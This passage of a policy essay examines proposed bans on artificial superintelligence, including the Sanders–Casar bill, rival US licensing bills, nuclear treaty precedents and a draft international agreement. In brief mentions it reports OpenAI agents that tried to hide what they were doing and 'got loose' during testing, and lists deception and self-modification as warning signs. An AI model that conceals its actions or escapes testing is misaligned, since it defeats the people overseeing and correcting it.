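Bans on weapons of mass destruction go further and punish making or possessing the thing. Sanders and Casar rely on this precedent. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes 20 years as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, without naming a statute. The closest match is a law against helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme. The penalty for making a bomb oneself is heavier:

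| Conduct | Federal law | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | 18 U.S.C. § 832 | Up to 20 years |
| Making or possessing a nuclear weapon | 42 U.S.C. §§ 2122 and 2272 | 25 years to life |
| Making or possessing a biological weapon | 18 U.S.C. § 175(a) | Any term, up to life |
| Possessing a biological agent without a good peaceful reason | 18 U.S.C. § 175(b) | Up to 10 years |
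| Making or possessing smallpox virus | 18 U.S.C. § 175c | 25 years to life |
| Making or possessing a chemical weapon | 18 U.S.C. §§ 229 and 229A | Any term, or life or death if someone is killed |
| Building superintelligence | Proposed | Up to 20 years |

None of these laws requires prosecutors to prove anything about the offender's opinions, though they must usually prove that he knew what he had. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man could not be guilty of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew that his rifle had the features of one. His views on machine guns were irrelevant. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a successionist who wanted humanity replaced and an engineer who wanted to cure her mother's cancer would commit the same offence by building the same system. Both could still argue in public that the ban was a mistake, because American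 law protects advocacy.

### Weapons and products

People make weapons to harm or at least threaten harm, while AI developers mean to produce something useful, and most of the statutes in the table treat that difference as decisive. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon only if its owner lacks a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the ban on biological weapons similarly exempts peaceful research. If Congress followed these models, it would forbid superintelligence only to people who planned to attack someone with it, so the law would not affect any AI company.

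Smallpox is the exception. A scientist who made the virus without the authority of the federal health secretary would face at least 25 years in prison, even if she was trying to develop a better vaccine. Congress evidently thought the virus too dangerous to rely on anyone's good intentions. Smallpox is a much better precedent for the Sanders–Casar bill than the atomic bomb, because the smallpox law covers well-meaning people who might have an accident.

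But everybody agrees that smallpox is deadly. It killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, while nobody has built a superintelligence. Germany's constitutional court drew a similar contrast between nuclear power and the Large Hadron Collider. The case against superintelligence is stronger than the one against the collider, because many of the people who understand the technology best are making that case. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill on the milder ground that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.

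Legislators need not wait for experts to agree. In *Jacobson*, the Supreme Court let Massachusetts choose between rival medical opinions. About two thirds of likely voters backed the Sanders–Casar proposal in a September poll. But the penalty in *Jacobson* was a five-dollar fine. Twenty years in prison is a severe penalty to impose based on a disputed forecast, and it would be easier to defend if it applied only to people who had ignored an explicit order to stop.

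The federal bans on nuclear weapons and smallpox exempt the government, which keeps thousands of warheads and a stock of the virus. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill includes no such exemption. If Congress added one, the law would stop companies from building superintelligence but still let the government take that risk.

### What exactly would be illegal

The American constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical instance of each crime and guess how risky it was, and they kept reaching different answers. The Court had less trouble with laws that require judging how dangerous a person's actual conduct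 was.

Sanders and Casar have already revised their definition of superintelligence. On 3 September it covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people in every area. The first definition might therefore have banned a product that was already on sale. The revised September text, as Stan describes it, covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

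The revised wording doesn't specify which humans the system has to beat. Suppose examiners draw up a list of 100 tasks, and a system does better than the average adult at 80 of them and better than the best specialist at 30. It is illegal if the comparison is with average adults, but not if it is with specialists. Whoever writes the list can also change the result by adding tasks that are easy for computers. In addition to high performance, the definition in a 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to CongressDocket's summary. That would exclude a highly capable system that only answers questions.

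The other half of the definition is even harder to apply. Nobody can safely test whether a system can destroy humanity, so a prosecutor would have to rely on predictions. Developers also discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer could learn from test results that she had already broken the law.

The bill's sponsors can reply that companies would rarely have to guess. Once the pause ended, a company would submit its plans to the department before development and learn in advance whether officials objected. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is also clear, but it measures the computing used to train a model rather than the model's danger, and programmers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a model trained with about a ninth of the operations would be just as capable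 and would escape the rules. Hawley's bill sets its threshold ten times higher, which suggests that such numbers are rough.

Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference between a ban and a warning sign matters because the OpenAI agents in the July incident tried to hide what they were doing. If any capacity to deceive makes a system illegal, the bill could ban models that millions of people already use.

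### Cures, growth and a ban with an end

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, argues that a ban would mean giving up medical cures and economic growth. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he too looks forward to "medical breakthroughs". His point is supported by the fact that some of the most useful scientific AI is narrow. AlphaFold, which won two of its makers a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, but it is useless for most other tasks.

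Narrow tools may not be enough, though, and the losses from going without superintelligence accumulate. If superintelligence would raise yearly growth from 2% to 3%, the economy would be about a third larger after 30 years with it than without it. If it would end the 10 million cancer deaths a year, and ordinary medicine never would, 40 years of a ban would allow 400 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, as many as the expected deaths from a 5% chance of extinction.

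Those assumptions favour the critics, because medicine is improving anyway and the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later. It also assumes that the risk stays constant. If ten years of safety research cut the risk to 0.5%, the expected deaths from building superintelligence would fall to 40 million, about as many as cancer causes in four years. So even people who accept a 5% estimate have a reason to want a ban that can be lifted.

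The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Its signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon.

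There are good reasons to require both scientific agreement and public approval. Scientists might agree that a superintelligence would be safe when most people still did not want to live with one, and the public might vote to approve a system that was going to kill them. With both conditions, specialists judge the facts and citizens judge whether the result is worth having, which is roughly what Robert Dahl would have wanted.

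Together they also set a very high threshold. If "broad consensus" means 90% of scientists, then a little over 10% can keep the ban in place whatever everyone else thinks. The Statement does not define "scientist", and many of the leading specialists work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. People who think delay is deadly will object that the rule gives the most pessimistic experts a veto. Its defenders would have to answer, as with any departure from neutrality, that an unnecessary delay is a smaller mistake than lifting the ban too early.

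The Sanders–Casar ban is written to be permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law signed by the president. That makes it easier to undo than Austria's ban on nuclear power, which is now part of that country's constitution. People who lost the vote on superintelligence could campaign to reverse the ban, but nobody would be left to do so after an extinction.

### Three less absolute bills

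Even some campaigners for AI safety think the Sanders–Casar bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that its sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three such approaches before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

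| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | The new department would monitor them |
| Central rule | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Models must meet government safety standards | No superintelligence at all, and a pause on advanced AI |
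| Could it slow development? | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, by limiting how fast capabilities grow | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, announced in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte, a California Republican, has not sponsored the revised version. Schiff had already backed independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and have since published a discussion draft. Maloy is its only Republican backer.

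The timing of government intervention matters as much as its strictness. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, but OpenAI's agents got loose during testing, before any release. The SAFE AI Act would have a model tested before its own developer used it, which covers more of the danger. A review just before release would come as late as the bird flu board's review in 2011, when the viruses already existed.

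Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let officials require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which would in effect let them forbid fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent a hacked network or a stolen database, but it is a weaker deterrent against extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

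The main drawback of the SAFE AI Act is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the law in January 2027, those measures would begin in the summer of 2028. Until then, much would depend on whether one official used the emergency power.

A licensing system treats the two sides of the dispute more evenly than a ban does. A company that wants to build superintelligence can apply, present its evidence and appeal, and people who fear the result can testify against the application. But someone who thinks superintelligence should never exist will see a licence as permission to risk her life, even if an official has reviewed the application.

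None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Fortune considers the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. All unfinished bills lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then have to decide which to revive.

### What a national majority cannot do

Even if the Sanders–Casar bill passed with the support of every American, it would not stop a laboratory in Shanghai. Casar says that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors propose negotiating during the pause, and the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on a global ban. But Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

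Countries have already tried to outlaw a catastrophic technology by majority vote. On 7 July 2017, a UN conference voted 122 to one to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. All nine countries with nuclear weapons stayed away, as did nearly all of America's NATO allies. The treaty took effect in January 2021, after 50 countries had ratified it.

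The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons binds only the states that join it. Under international law, a state must consent to a treaty before it has duties under it, so any state can stay out, however lopsided the vote to adopt it. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend to sign, ratify "or ever become party to it". More than 70 countries have joined, but none of them had nuclear weapons, so the treaty has not eliminated any warheads.

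The 122 votes also don't show that most people in the world wanted the treaty. Each state had one vote, whatever its population, and the nine nuclear-armed countries contain nearly half of humanity. Nobody asked the citizens of those countries, some of whom would like to disarm. The treaty's supporters mainly hope that it will make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did for poison gas. That may take decades and depends on governments caring about shame.

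Even a treaty that the powerful countries join may fail if nobody checks that they comply. The Soviet Union ratified the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no system of inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### A draft agreement for the whole world

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft tries to avoid both these failures. It starts with the United States and China, the two countries that could most easily defeat it, and relies on inspection instead of trust.

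The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing AI could stay in use. Inspectors would track specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A group secretly running 16 of those chips at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

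That calculation holds only if training methods don't improve. With a method ten times as efficient, 16 chips could do the same work in six months. The draft therefore also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This is its most troubling provision for a free society, because much of that research is mathematics that people write down and share. Governments already keep some weapons designs secret, but this ban would require them to police a much larger field, where a forbidden discovery might also improve a medical tool.

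Some states would refuse to join. Members would first offer them access to the benefits of permitted AI, while denying chips to those that still refused. If a country still seemed to be building superintelligence, the draft would allow increasingly severe measures, up to sabotage or military force. Unlike the nuclear treaty, the ban could therefore be enforced against states that never consented to it.

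Mill's harm principle supports this if the danger is real, since a government has no more right than a person to risk killing everyone else. But the UN Charter lets states use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, which any of the Council's five permanent members can veto. China or the United States could therefore block approval of any action against itself, which is another reason the draft needs both of them.

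Force would also impose a risk. Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country has a 2% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people. That is 20 million expected deaths, the same as a 0.25% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Someone who thinks the project has a 5% chance of killing everyone will think the attack justified if nothing milder would work, while someone who puts that chance at 0.01% will think the attack 25 times more dangerous than the project. The country under attack would probably take the second view and see itself as the victim of a reckless gamble.

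Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. National bans are also unlikely. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.
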